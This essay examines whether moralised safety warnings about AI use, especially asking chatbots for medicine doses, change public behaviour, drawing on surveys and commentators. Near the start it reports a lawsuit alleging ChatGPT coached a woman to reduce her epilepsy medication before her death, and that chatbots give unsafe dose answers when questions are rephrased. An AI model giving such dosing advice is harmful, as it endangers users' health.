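# How moralising safety warnings changes whether the public heeds them, with AI use as the main case

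## What a moralised warning is, and what it means to heed one

A safety warning tells people about a risk so that they will act on it. A moralised warning also judges those who ignore the risk, treating this as a fault of character or a breach of duty. Much of the research on such messages comes from public health, where smoking, obesity, tuberculosis and vaccine refusal have all been stigmatised at some time. People now moralise warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) too. Critics describe chatbots such as ChatGPT as unreliable, and sometimes also as tools that a serious or decent person would not use.

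A moralised warning usually rests on moralisation, a slower process by which a preference or habit becomes a matter of right and wrong. *Moralization and Mismoralization in Public Health* (Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik, 2022) gives cigarettes as the classic case. Smoking was once a matter of taste, even of fashion, but came to look immoral as its harms became known. According to the research review in *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, people experience moralised attitudes as objectively true, want to punish those who violate them, and change them less readily than other attitudes.

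### One risk, two warnings

A fifth of US adults use chatbots for medical advice, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey. Asking a chatbot how much of a medicine to take, for example, is risky because a safe dose depends on the person. UVA Health's *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control* describes an iron supplement that the writer takes on her doctor's advice but that would not be suitable for her three-year-old. Chatbots also often give good answers at first and unsafe ones later, when the user rephrases the question, according to a doctor quoted in Lassen News' *California Poison Control System warns*. Harrison Dupré's *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (2026) reported that a family is suing OpenAI over the death of a woman who had consulted ChatGPT about cutting down her epilepsy medicine.

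A health agency might word a warning like this:

> Chatbots can get medicine doses wrong, because a safe dose depends on age, weight, timing and the exact product. If you are unsure, call the Poison Help line. It is free and open day and night.

Or like this:

> Chatbots can get medicine doses wrong, because a safe dose depends on age, weight, timing and the exact product. Never ask one for a dose. Only a careless parent would risk a child's life to avoid a phone call.

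Both versions open with the same factual claim about danger, which evidence can show to be true, false or out of date. The plain version then gives advice, which names a better option and leaves the choice with the reader. Advice is only as useful as the alternative it offers, and here the alternative is good because specialists answer the American poison line at any hour. The moralised version replaces the advice with a command, "never ask one", which leaves no choice and rests on the authority of whoever issues it. It ends with blame, a judgement on the kind of parent who would ask.

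Danger, advice, command and blame can each appear in a warning without the others. Medicine labels, for example, often give commands without blaming anyone. Each can also fail in its own way. Readers may disbelieve a claim about danger, or lack the means to follow advice. A command can provoke reactance, the anger and counter-arguing that follow when a message seems to take away a person's freedom to choose. Readers may find blame unjust, or accept it and feel too ashamed to talk. An experimenter who showed the two versions above to two groups of parents would learn little about the effect of blame, because the versions differ in three respects. Isolating that effect would require two versions that differ only in blame. Many disagreements about "tone" come from comparisons that vary more than one thing.

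Poison centres mostly keep to danger and advice. America's Poison Centers' *AI Medical Diagnosis* acknowledges that asking ChatGPT is convenient, then offers an online tool with recommendations that experts write and update. Rutgers' *Even AI Knows Its Limits* describes a pregnant 32-year-old woman who took her husband's antidepressant by mistake and asked an AI platform about it. The reply gave her the Poison Help line number, and within minutes she was talking to a specialist. Diane Calello, who directs the New Jersey Poison Control Center, said the interesting part was not that the woman had asked AI first, which a moralising campaigner would have made the focus.

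A warning that doesn't mention blame may still bring it to the reader's mind. Brown (2018), in *Resisting Moralisation in Health Promotion*, argues that telling people about a risk so that they can choose better implies that they now understand it and can control what they do. People look for understanding and control before they hold someone responsible, so on this account even a leaflet with no word of reproach can make blame more likely. Brown calls this mechanism plausible but does not claim to have established it. If it does operate, plain and moralised warnings differ only in degree.

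### Moral content and moralism

Blame can also be fair. Brown defines moralism as applying contentious moral standards to other people's conduct. Criticising drunk drivers, who endanger strangers, does not count as moralism in this sense, because hardly anyone disputes the standard behind the criticism. It helps to separate the moral content of a warning, which concerns harm to somebody else, from moralism, which is blame that does not fit the act or the person.

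Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik call it "mismoralization" when people treat a matter as a moral one without sufficient grounds. They trace the mistake to missing facts, irrelevant facts or a wrong idea of what causes what. Blame, they argue, requires that the person knew what the act might cause and had control over it.

Tuberculosis is their historical case. Doctors thought it was hereditary until about 1880. Once they understood that it was infectious, people had a real duty to take reasonable care not to pass it on. The campaigns that followed went much further, with talk of salvation and crusade, and put the burden on housewives and on the poor, whose living conditions made infection far more likely. The duty not to infect others was moral content, but condemning people for having caught the disease was moralism, since they had little control over it.

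They reach the same verdict on catching Covid-19, which nearly everyone was going to do eventually, however careful they were. Their argument about people who declined Covid vaccines is more open to challenge. In 2022 they held that vaccination by then mainly protected the person vaccinated, but they allowed that it might somewhat lower the chance of infecting others. They therefore differ from a defender of blame over how large a risk to other people must be before imposing it is wrong, given that everyone imposes small risks daily, and research on messages cannot settle that question.

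The same test gives mixed results for people who take dosing advice from a chatbot. An adult who asks about their own tablets mainly endangers themselves, as does someone who takes up a dangerous sport. A parent who doses a child on a chatbot's answer endangers someone else, so a warning to parents has moral content. Whether a given parent deserves blame still depends on what they knew and could control. Users now get fewer reminders that an answer may be wrong. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that an average of 26 per cent of chatbot answers carried a medical disclaimer in 2022, compared with under 1 per cent in 2025. Harm reduction groups, which help people do risky things more safely without requiring them to stop, observe that some people ask AI about drugs because they feel too stigmatised to ask a clinician, so earlier blame helped to cause the behaviour that a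 new warning would condemn.

Whether blame is deserved and whether it works are separate questions. Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik accept that moralising an issue can be justified and still produce stigma or reactance. In *Should governments moralize health?*, Kraaijeveld (2025) sorts moral messages by their target (persons, behaviour or society as a whole) and by whether they praise or condemn. British officials' "don't kill granny" and the gentler "protect ya grandma!" appeal to the same duty, the first by warning against harm and the second by encouraging protection. Kraaijeveld finds only praise of a healthy society acceptable for governments, and only under conditions that include robust evidence that the message works. He distrusts even praise of good behaviour because it easily turns into condemnation. "Responsible parents call the poison line" blames nobody explicitly, but it implies that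 a parent who asked a chatbot instead was irresponsible.

### Five things that can happen next

People can respond to a warning in at least five ways, and the differences matter more than whether it "worked". The table uses the example of a parent who used to ask a chatbot about doses.

| Result | What the parent does afterwards | Likely answer to "Will you ask a chatbot about doses again?" |
|---|---|---|
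| Heeded | Calls a pharmacist or the poison line about doses, and uses chatbots for other things | No |
| Ignored | Carries on as before | Yes |
| Backfire | Asks the chatbot more than before | Yes |
| Concealment | Carries on as before, and keeps it from the doctor | No |
| Over-correction | Stops asking chatbots about health at all, even where the answers are safe and useful | No |

Concealing AI use can be worse than openly ignoring a warning, because a doctor who does not know where a dose came from has no reason to check it. Over-correction is easy to mistake for success. The woman in the Rutgers account reached a specialist through a chatbot. A reader who followed the advice to "never ask one" would have lost that route, though the woman might have phoned anyway. Researchers who study how people use AI advice call this general error underreliance.

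A single question about whether people intend to do what they were warned against can't distinguish these results. People who heed the warning, conceal their behaviour or over-correct all answer "no", while the parent who ignored the warning and the parent who became more determined both answer "yes". Telling backfire from disregard requires a comparison group that saw no warning. Detecting concealment requires a record of what people did, or at least answers they trust to be anonymous, and detecting over-correction requires asking about the harmless uses too. Even a sincere "no" is weak evidence of what someone will do. Brown cites behavioural research in which people keep up unhealthy habits although they know the consequences and often want to stop.

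Moral language makes the difficulty worse because it marks one answer as the good one just before the investigator asks the question. This complicates some of the best-known evidence that moral language works. Kraaijeveld cites a pandemic study by Misiak and colleagues in which moral messages, above all appeals to heroism, raised people's prosocial intentions more than non-moral messages did. He also cites work by Zhang, who found that readers were more favourable to the flu vaccine, and more inclined to get it, after a message about the duty to protect others than after one about protecting themselves. Such results may reflect people who later got the vaccine, or equally people who had just learned which answer would make them look good.

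### Concern and use rise together

Warnings about AI now reach a public that is already uneasy. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported that 52 per cent of US adults in June 2026 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. The sample was 3,488 people, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Nearly all of the rise came between December 2022, when the figure was 38 per cent, and the summer of 2023, when it reached 52 per cent. It has hardly changed since. In 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained them first (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026), but that change of wording cannot account for the rise, which came later.

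Chatbot use rose steeply over part of the same period. In August 2024, 33 per cent of adults said they had ever used a chatbot; in February 2026, 49 per cent said they do. Pew had also changed this question, from "have you ever used" to "do you ever use", which if anything should have lowered the later figure, because it excludes people who tried a chatbot once and gave it up. The pattern is sharpest among young adults. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2024 and 2026 the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose from 39 to 55 per cent, while the share using chatbots rose from 55 to 66 per cent.

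Concern and use can therefore grow together, so a campaign that raises worry does not necessarily change what anyone does. The figures come from separate surveys, however, so they do not show that the same people became both more worried and more active, and concern about AI in general may have more to do with jobs than with advice about medication doses. Pew's questions to people who do not use chatbots are somewhat more relevant. Among them, 45 per cent gave distrust of the answers as a major reason for not using chatbots, while 3 per cent gave fear that others would judge them as a major reason and another 11 per cent called it a minor one. By their own account, doubts about accuracy keep far more people away than fear of judgement does. But the survey is poorly suited to detecting concealment, because people who use chatbots in secret may have told Pew that they do not use them.

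### Three views

People who argue about moralised warnings hold, broadly, one of three views. Some think moral judgement drives people away, because readers who feel accused reject the advice or carry on in secret. Others think some uses of AI deserve judgement because they harm other people, and that open disapproval changes norms even if it annoys the people it targets. A third group thinks tone matters little compared with what a warning contains and who issues it. The three groups disagree about whether people are put off by blame itself, by the command that often comes with it, or by distrust of the speaker. They also disagree about the period over which to judge a warning, since a message that irritates readers now may be part of a campaign that makes a habit unacceptable in twenty years. And they disagree about how much AI use harms others, which determines whether the blame is moral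 content or moralism. Hardly any experiments have varied blame alone in a warning about AI use. All three groups rely on research about smoking, vaccines and other older disputes, and how well it carries over depends on how closely using a chatbot resembles smoking or refusing a vaccine.

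## The view that moralised warnings drive people away

Many people who object to moralised warnings about AI are critics of AI themselves, and they object because they want criticism to work. They argue that blame threatens listeners' good opinion of themselves, which listeners then have to protect while also weighing the risk. In their view, listeners respond either by defending the habit, finding fault with the warning or whoever issued it, or by keeping the habit and hiding it. The speaker then loses the chance to inform them, because people who are busy arguing take little in and nobody can advise them about something they conceal.

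Any of these steps could fail while the others hold. People may feel accused and change anyway, or hide a habit from one adviser but discuss it with another. The conclusion also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that a plain warning would have kept some of the listeners whom blame drove away. Some people ignore every warning, so their indifference is not evidence against moralised ones.

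### Why blame might threaten the listener

Plott's *Coming to Terms with My AI Guilt* (2026) is a law librarian's account of making a revision game for first-year students. She used AI to help build the slides, answer key and scoresheet, then checked and adapted them. She writes that admitting this makes her stomach turn, although nobody has directly told her that she cut corners. Her case fits Brown's suggestion that people can feel blamed even when no one has blamed them. But Plott did not hide her AI use, since she published the admission under her own name.

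Blame is harder to accept when it looks unfair, and the law professor Lawrence Lessig argues in *Against AI-shaming* (2026) that much AI shaming is unfair. AI shaming means judging people or their work negatively for real or suspected use of AI. Lessig does not use AI to write, so he isn't defending his own habit. In a passage quoted in Willison's *A quote from Lawrence Lessig* (2026), Lessig observes that important people constantly rely on others to write for them and prepare what they say, and that everyone knows this and ignores it. He asks why ordinary people should not have the same privilege, and adds that a culture that shames them for using AI should, to be consistent, shame the powerful for using staff.

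*AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) applies the same comparison to job seekers who polish a CV or cover letter with AI, since wealthy applicants have always had human help. It reserves moral judgement for people who use AI to deceive, by lying about their identity or experience or by cheating in an interview. Sarkar (2025), in *AI Could Have Written This*, goes further and treats the accusation of using AI as a class insult.

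Lessig's argument is about fairness and includes no prediction about behaviour. It matters here because it gives people who are blamed for using AI a ready answer, which they can use to dismiss the warning along with the blame. The argument also suits some uses of AI better than others. With a speech or a cover letter, the complaint is mostly about credit and effort. With a medicine dose, the rich person's equivalent of a chatbot is a private doctor, who knows the patient and answers for mistakes. Blaming people who have no such doctor may well be unfair, but that doesn't reduce the risk to them. Lessig's *Against AI-Shaming v2* (2026) takes up judicial opinions written by AI, which are an even harder case. American judges have long had clerks draft opinions for them, so the comparison with staff is close, but a judge's errors affect the people in the case, which gives a warning to judges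 real moral content.

### Quieter, but still using it

Anil Dash, a technologist and longtime critic of the big technology companies, makes the fullest case that stigma fails in practice. In *Why shaming people about AI slop isn’t enough to stop Big AI* (2026), he argues that people with moral objections to AI lack the money and power of the companies promoting it, so they resort to stigmatising its users and its output (often insulted as "slop"). Dash shares the objections, but he thinks shame rarely stops people from using the products and "just makes them quieter about it."

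Dash's first comparison is with Facebook. When the harms of social networks became visible, activists and academics who favoured other platforms tried to shame people into leaving the dominant ones. People still sound half-embarrassed when they mention that they are "still" on Facebook, but their embarrassment doesn't hurt the owners as long as the company profits from them. His second comparison is with Uber. The #DeleteUber campaign, early in Donald Trump's first term, briefly frightened the company's leaders. They adapted to the criticism, and most people have since forgotten that they were supposed to be angry. Dash concludes that technology investors and executives have already "priced" shame into their plans, as something they expect and can withstand.

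Shame failed in different ways in the two comparisons. People stayed ashamed of using Facebook but kept using it, while the shame of using Uber faded. The Facebook example is also weaker than it looks, because the number of embarrassed people who stayed doesn't show how many left out of embarrassment. Dash cites no company document for the claim about pricing, which he infers from how the companies make money. The inference is reasonable for revenue from existing users, since an ashamed subscriber pays the same fee as a proud one. But ashamed users are unlikely to recommend a product to friends, which could reduce a company's revenue.

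Other critics of AI have reached a similar conclusion. *Rainy Day Thoughts on AI* (2026) calls refusing to use AI and telling others to refuse it "righteous but ineffective", because people won't stop using AI any more than they will suddenly stop smoking. The comparison allows for slower change, since smoking became much rarer in many countries over several decades. Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, lists surveillance, lost livelihoods, propaganda and carbon emissions among AI's harms. She sympathises with people who abstain and thinks boycotts might help, but she doesn't think they can make AI go away.

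Dash also concedes that the stigma has been "pretty effective" among artists, designers and other creative people, which complicates his case. Most of them, he says, dislike the look of AI output or feel betrayed on learning that AI made something they had enjoyed, and fan communities enforce the standard strictly. So disapproval does seem to govern behaviour where people share a standard and watch one another.

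An episode among fan-fiction writers suggests that some of this conformity is only on the surface. Penn (2026), in *The AI Hypocrisy*, reports that writers on Archive of Our Own, a large fan-fiction site, had unwittingly pasted a formatting tag from the chatbot Claude into their stories. Some of them had publicly opposed AI. After readers responded angrily, people hurriedly edited stories, removed archived copies or deleted their accounts. This is the kind of concealment the second step predicts, in a community where moral disapproval of AI is strong. Penn, a consultant writing on his own blog the day after the story broke, takes this to mean that many more people use AI than one would think. The tags can't be used to estimate how many, because they expose only the writers who copied carelessly. They also don't show how many fan-fiction writers gave up AI, or never tried it, because their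 community disapproved.

### Keeping people within reach

Dash's remedy is to offer people something better. He complains that critics usually present a choice between the most harmful tools and no tools at all. He contrasts this with the first campaign video of Zohran Mamdani, later elected mayor of New York, who went to a part of the Bronx that had swung towards Trump and asked people why. Mamdani listened without arguing, then asked whether frozen rents, free buses and affordable childcare would make their lives better. Dash would similarly ask people who make AI slop whether they would rather have tools that helped them make something amazing and brought them into a community of creators. He doubts that anybody would say no, but that is a guess, and one campaign whose success had many other causes is weak evidence for it. The better tools also have to be available. A parent with a question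 about a dose can ring the poison line tonight, whereas Dash says that publicly owned and accountable AI tools are still being built.

An older version of this idea, from public health, does not depend on a replacement. In the 1980s HIV spread quickly among people who injected drugs and shared needles. Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs concluded in its 1988 report *AIDS and Drug Misuse* that HIV was a greater danger to individual and public health than drug misuse itself. It said services must therefore put preventing infection first, including among people who went on injecting. The council kept abstinence as its ultimate goal, but held that pursuing it must not undo any reduction in risk a person had already made.

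This is the principle of harm reduction. It doesn't require anyone to approve of the behaviour, but it does require contact. A syringe exchange can help only the people who walk in, and people who expect a lecture have a reason to stay away, so the service works partly because staff don't judge. A pharmacist following the same principle might ask a customer what the chatbot told them and check the answer against the label. People who ask AI about drugs to avoid a clinician's judgement are an example of the third step of the argument.

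The comparison with syringe exchanges is limited, because the exchanges gave visitors something they wanted and saw many of them again. A poster or on-screen warning reaches a reader once, and a reader who takes offence and ignores it has no relationship to end. The argument that moralising makes people break off contact is therefore most persuasive for doctors, teachers and employers, who meet the same people repeatedly and depend on what those people tell them.

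Moral judgement can also cut critics off from one another. Cecile describes friends who have been tearing each other apart over AI for months, and says that people who do not know her take her for a shill or a fascist when she argues that AI is here to stay. Dash gets messages telling him to hug Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Requarth, discussing columnists who use AI, suggests that many writers on the political left see such use as siding with an enemy, and so punish it with the zeal of an excommunication. He grants that the shaming can be described as maintaining editorial standards, but doubts that it is productive. If critics treat a correction as a betrayal, their mistakes go uncorrected. Cecile thinks that some common charges against AI, such as harm from infrasound, are close to pseudoscience, and that others, such as water use, matter less than people suppose. Critics who repeat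 these charges give opponents an easy reason to dismiss their other criticisms.

In *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello concludes from this that people with moral objections should stay in the debate about how to govern AI. She does not ask them to drop their objections. Companies have money and lobbyists, and can easily brush off critics whose facts are wrong. She also thinks keeping the fiercest critics talking is harder than getting AI's champions to build responsibly. Her research measured public attitudes and did not examine how companies behave, so it does not support that comparison.

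### Stopping as success or as loss

Dash wants fewer people to use the big companies' products, whereas Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto who supervised Oldemburgo de Mello's doctorate, worries that people who condemn AI miss out on something useful. In his summary of a talk, in Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), he argues that moralisation makes people ignore evidence, forgo benefits and treat a factual question as already settled. In surveys he and Oldemburgo de Mello conducted with colleagues for *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most people did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said that proof of its benefits would not change their minds.

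They call this consequence insensitivity: holding to a judgement even if the thing judged proved safe and beneficial. Dash's argument leaves out this drawback. A parent who avoids chatbots because they get doses wrong can reconsider if the chatbots improve, but an improvement gives no reason to reconsider to a parent who avoids them because decent parents don't ask chatbots. The moralised warning has then produced over-correction. Someone who gives up ChatGPT for good out of shame is a gain by Dash's measure, but quite possibly a loss by Inzlicht's.

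Inzlicht's talk also reports that people who moralised AI more were more likely to refuse a useful AI tool months later, even though this left them worse off. Because the attitude was measured first, it is less likely that the refusal produced it. This does not show that warnings produced it, because people may moralise AI for other reasons. Nor is giving up a benefit in itself a sign of muddled thinking, since people who boycott a product usually expect to lose something by it. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that an absolute moral objection to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what researchers know about AI and about how people moralise.

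Inzlicht accepts some moralising, but thinks people should do it as little as possible and, when they do, should attend to consequences and let evidence change their minds. He thinks some fixed moral rules are necessary but warns that they can lead people badly astray, citing the condemnation of homosexuality. In *What Worries Me About AI and What Doesn't*, Inzlicht (2025) calls much scepticism about AI overblown and some of it legitimate. According to the Decoding the Gurus podcast episode *The Moral Dilemmas of AI with Michael Inzlicht* (2026), he also co-wrote a paper arguing that AI may take away the effort that makes thinking, writing and social life worthwhile. By his standard, a warning may say that a use of AI wrongs somebody, provided that the speaker would withdraw the charge if the harm turned out not to exist.

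### Changing a company and changing a person

Dash's two comparisons, that Facebook kept its users and that Uber outlasted its critics, mostly concern companies. A company can survive a campaign that changes many people's behaviour. Uber told investors in its 2019 prospectus that hundreds of thousands of customers had stopped using its service within days of #DeleteUber. Dash is right that the company recovered, but for a while the campaign changed what customers did, which he says shame rarely does. Uber's figure could encourage anyone who wants to keep particular people from particular mistakes rather than defeat a company.

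Shame may also work best in places too small to affect any company's revenue. In *Have You No Shame, Sir?*, Harvard student Shlomchik (2026) calls for "a culture of AI shame" at his university, where he sees students cheat openly with AI and talk about it loudly at dinner. He argues that cheating lowers the quality of everyone's education, which makes his criticism a moral one. His classmates know one another and live under common rules, much like Dash's fan communities. Shlomchik is making a proposal and reports no results.

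Others defend shaming as a way to challenge the powerful. Bryson (2026), who works on AI and ethics, recalls in *Dignity* that the mathematician and author Cathy O'Neil once invited her over to dispute Bryson's claim that bullying and shunning are problems and not solutions. According to Bryson, who disagreed with her, O'Neil thought that bullying and shaming were the whole point of protest. Bryson sees protest as a way for citizens to communicate how much they care about something and how much time they would give to it. O'Neil's position does not directly support blaming users, because protesters usually shame institutions or officials, whereas a moralised warning about AI blames the user, who may be as powerless as the people Lessig defends.

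Those who think moralised warnings drive people away can reply that Dash does make a claim about individuals, and that chatbot use is unusually easy to hide. Smokers smell of smoke, but a student who asks Claude to summarise the reading can stop mentioning it at dinner. The students in Shlomchik's dining hall could therefore talk less about chatbots without doing any more of the reading.

A further reply is that shame makes some people stop but makes others hide what they do. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 parents ask a chatbot about doses and 40 of them mention it to a pharmacist, who catches any mistake. The other 60 doses go unchecked. If a moralised warning persuades 30 parents to stop, but only 10 of the 70 who carry on tell the pharmacist, 60 doses still go unchecked. If a plain warning persuaded only 10 parents to stop, but half of the other 90 told the pharmacist, the number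 would fall to 45. The reply fails if parents seldom mention chatbots to pharmacists anyway, because blame could then do little to make them less open.

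## The view that AI use should be judged in moral terms

Someone who counts unchecked doses judges a warning only by what its audience does next. People who think AI use should be judged in moral terms reply that a warning also describes an act, and that the description can be wrong. In *A case for AI taboos*, Schneider tells of a young software developer who asked a senior colleague for feedback and got a reply pasted from a chatbot. The colleague named the chatbot, but the developer had already asked a chatbot and now wanted a person's judgement.

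A practical warning would tell the colleague that chatbot feedback may contain mistakes. But the complaint was that the colleague had given no thought to somebody who had asked for feedback, and it would stand even if every word of the feedback were correct. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021), a review of the research, distinguishes moral convictions from preferences, which people happily let others differ on, and from conventions, which bind only within a group, such as the side of the road to drive on. People take moral convictions to hold everywhere, whatever the authorities say. A warning that mentions only danger treats the act as a preference, so readers may decide that the risk is worth taking. That is their decision if they alone bear the risk, but if somebody else bears it, the warning has left out the main reason not to take it.

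A reader commenting on Inzlicht's newsletter, Speak Now Regret Later, complains that when the Pope raised moral concerns about AI, commentators answered smaller questions about government power or social status. If so, critics may use moral language because nothing else gets the moral question heard.

This argument supports including moral content in a warning, but it doesn't by itself support blame. A warning can state the duty by saying "She asked for your judgement, so give her yours." Adding "Only a lazy mentor would paste a chatbot's answer" criticises the mentor's character without making the duty any clearer.

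### Whose harm, and whose doing

The argument for judging AI use in moral terms depends on who is harmed, and AI use can harm different people. It also depends on who causes the harm, because blaming users for a company's decision is unfair even when someone has been harmed.

| Harm | Who mainly bears it | Whose decisions mainly cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Passing off a chatbot's words as one's own judgement | The person deceived | The user's |
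| Sending out unchecked work | Whoever has to review or rely on it | The user's |
| Lost work | Workers | Employers' and AI companies' |
| Copied art and writing | Artists and writers | The companies that train the models |
| A wrong answer to a question about oneself | The user | The user's, and the company's that offered the answer |
| Weaker skills | The user | The user's, and sometimes an employer's that required the tool |

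The case for judging users morally is strongest in the first two rows. A parent who gives a child a dose because a chatbot recommended it belongs in the same group.

In *Against Vibes Part 2*, Bowman (2026) reaches a similar division from an explicit rule that people must not cause harm they can reasonably foresee if they have a harmless alternative. Bowman, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, holds that someone who submits a thoughtless research paper has wasted the reviewers' time, and that the author is at fault, not the model. He doubts that one person's use of a chatbot puts anyone out of work, since managers decide on layoffs. He concludes that people have no general duty to avoid using these models, but that everyone has a duty to deny power to the AI industry, which he accuses of taking it from workers.

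The two conclusions fit together only if ordinary use gives the industry no power. Bowman thinks it gives none, because the companies run on debt and investors' money and appear to lose money on most subscriptions. This is the weakest step in his case, since investors fund AI companies partly because so many people use their products, and each user may therefore add a little to the industry's power. Bowman condemns harm "no matter how small", so if he is wrong about the money, his own rule would count against much of the use he permits.

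Bowman treats copying work to train AI as a copyright question and cannot see whom it harms. Writers and artists tend to describe the wrong differently. The fiction writers in *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a study of queer and disabled authors, all agreed that anyone training models on copyrighted work should get the creators' consent and pay them. Almost all the creative workers in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) wanted companies to ask them first. They also wanted to know how long a company would keep their work, and worried that consent given once might hurt them later, as the technology improved. Their complaint doesn't depend on lost sales, just as reading someone's diary wrongs them even if nothing comes of it.

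Even so, companies did the copying. Whether a person who asks for a picture shares in the wrong depends on whether it is wrong to benefit from what others did without permission, and people also disagree about that in cases that don't involve AI.

Weaker skills and wrong answers seem to call for advice rather than judgement, because the person taking the risk is also the one harmed. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) argues that these systems invite users to experience their output as meaningful expression, so a user's misplaced trust may be partly caused by the product. If so, responsibility shifts towards the company, which is no reason to blame the user. Schneider, by contrast, supports taboos on some kinds of use. He thinks people are poor judges of their own exposure, and that cultures protect them with taboos that deliberately go further than the danger does, such as a ban on running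 beside a swimming pool. He would like a taboo on giving chatbots humanlike names, even for users who feel sure they won't mistake one for a person. He admits that taboos can be wrong and that people can forget what they are for. A taboo that goes further than the danger also makes people over-correct, by design.

### Criticism of companies that users take personally

The linguist Emily Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney, who write a newsletter exposing what they regard as AI hype, reject the idea that careful users can make AI acceptable. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) argue that acknowledging the harms while making room for "responsible" use is an untenable middle ground. They blame the systems, the companies that make them and the governments those companies influence. They do not defend shaming users,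 and they say their criticism does not rest on anyone's personal ethics.

Bender and Muldowney report that users take criticism of the technology as an accusation that they are bad people, and that "tensions flare". They have noticed this pattern in discussions but have not measured it. It fits the earlier suggestion that people can feel blamed by a message that contains no blame.

Their other complaints concern the replies they get:

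- People with real unmet needs, such as access to health advice, take doubts about the tool as indifference to the need.
- People who eat meat or fly are told that they may not object to data centres, which Bender and Muldowney call a recipe for doing nothing about anything.
- People cite scientific results achieved with "AI", although the label covers many unrelated technologies.
- People say that plain criticism will "turn others away".
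- People say that AI is dangerous for others but that they themselves know how to use it carefully.

The complaint that moralising turns others away is directly relevant to the second view. Bender and Muldowney suspect that it often means "this makes me uncomfortable". That may be true of some people who make the complaint, but their motives don't show whether listeners do turn away.

Bender and Muldowney ask how careful users would know that they are safe if the tool can dull their judgement. People who accept wrong answers without noticing will feel just as careful as people who catch them. Bender and Muldowney add that talking up one's own use sets others a risky example. This comes close to criticising users after all, and a reader who feels accused is not entirely wrong.

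Their practical advice is to stop treating different technologies as one thing, and to ask what need a tool would meet and what else could meet it. They accept optical character recognition, software that turns images of text into text, which journalists and researchers have used for years. A warning about medicine doses that followed their approach might be "Companies are selling chatbots that get doses wrong, and they should answer for it. The Poison Help line is free." This makes a moral accusation, but it isn't a moralised warning in the sense used here, because it accuses the company and not the parent.

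### Conviction as a motive

Moral language may also motivate people who already agree. Skitka and colleagues measure moral conviction by asking people how far their feelings about an issue are connected to their core moral beliefs, rather than deciding in advance which issues are moral. In an analysis they cite, covering 21 data sets, 40 issues and 39,085 cases, people with stronger moral conviction about a cause or candidate were more likely to vote or campaign. The link was equally strong on the political left and right, and it remained after researchers controlled for how strongly people held their views and how much difference they thought political action could make.

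Three studies examined why moral conviction is linked to the intention to act. They covered a graduate assistants' strike, a drive to unionise university staff and a dispute over compulsory tests for students. In each, a sense of obligation accounted for the link, while belief that the action would succeed did not. People who act out of obligation will join a campaign that looks likely to fail, as many campaigns do at the start. Hidden Brain's *Moral Combat*, a podcast interview with Skitka, attributes American drunk-driving laws to past moral convictions. *Does crossing a moral line justify collective means?* (2022) followed people over time and found that seeing a moral violation made them more willing to act together, partly by strengthening their moral conviction and their sense of belonging to a group that shared it.

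This is good evidence for using moral language in a campaign to regulate AI companies, which is where Bender and Muldowney want the pressure applied, but weaker evidence for using it in warnings to users. Voting and demonstrating are public acts in support of a cause, whereas people ask a chatbot about a dose privately, for convenience. The closest evidence on AI is the link between moralising it and later refusing to use it, which *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* estimates as a 42 per cent drop in use for a one-standard-deviation rise in moralisation scores. But a poster that calls people careless may not convince them that using AI is wrong. Skitka and colleagues describe a model in which trying to influence people's moral feelings can provoke reactance, making them hold their original view more firmly.

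Moral conviction also has drawbacks. People with strong convictions keep further away from those who disagree, including physically in studies of where they choose to sit, and they dislike politicians who compromise. In one experiment, participants who had read about a legal decision that offended their morals were more likely to steal the pen they had been lent. *The Problem with Morality* (Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) reviews similar findings and lists the rejection of science and technology among the harms of moral conviction. Conviction does give people some protection from pressure to conform, presumably including an employer's pressure to use a tool they think harmful, but the same independence makes them hard to correct when they have the facts wrong.

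### What a community will accept

Disapproval can change behaviour without changing anyone's convictions. Westra, in *Virtue signaling and moral progress*, borrows the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms, in which people follow a norm because they believe that most of the people whose opinion matters to them follow it, and that most of them think everyone should. They need not agree with the norm themselves. People queue for a bus because others are queuing and would be angry with anyone who pushed in.

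Westra's example of a norm that outlived its justification is duelling in Britain, drawn from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Gentlemen knew the moral and religious arguments against duelling but fought anyway, because they would lose their honour if they refused. One man, writing his will the night before he was killed, called the duel an "irreligious step" that custom forced on him. According to Appiah, the practice ended once a popular press let ordinary people ridicule it and duelling became ungentlemanly. Smoking is the usual modern example, and its history is longer and more mixed. Westra also cites the movement to shame frequent flyers, which coincided with falls in air travel in several countries, but this evidence doesn't show that the movement caused them.

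Some of Schneider's proposed taboos would work this way. If people privately find raw chatbot text insulting but send it to one another because everyone seems to accept it, a few embarrassing refusals could end the habit. Schneider insists that breaking a taboo must carry some penalty, though he says it can be moderate and even compassionate.

People who condemn AI in public may be virtue signalling, or using moral talk to improve their reputations. The philosopher Neil Levy defends public moral statements as a legitimate part of moral discussion because they show others how many people hold a view and how confidently they hold it, both of which are evidence. A traveller who asks the way to the station, for example, reasonably trusts "two blocks, then first right" over "I think it might be down that street?" without any further argument. Levy adds that people who take a moral position can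 be condemned for not living up to it, which gives them a reason not to take one lightly.

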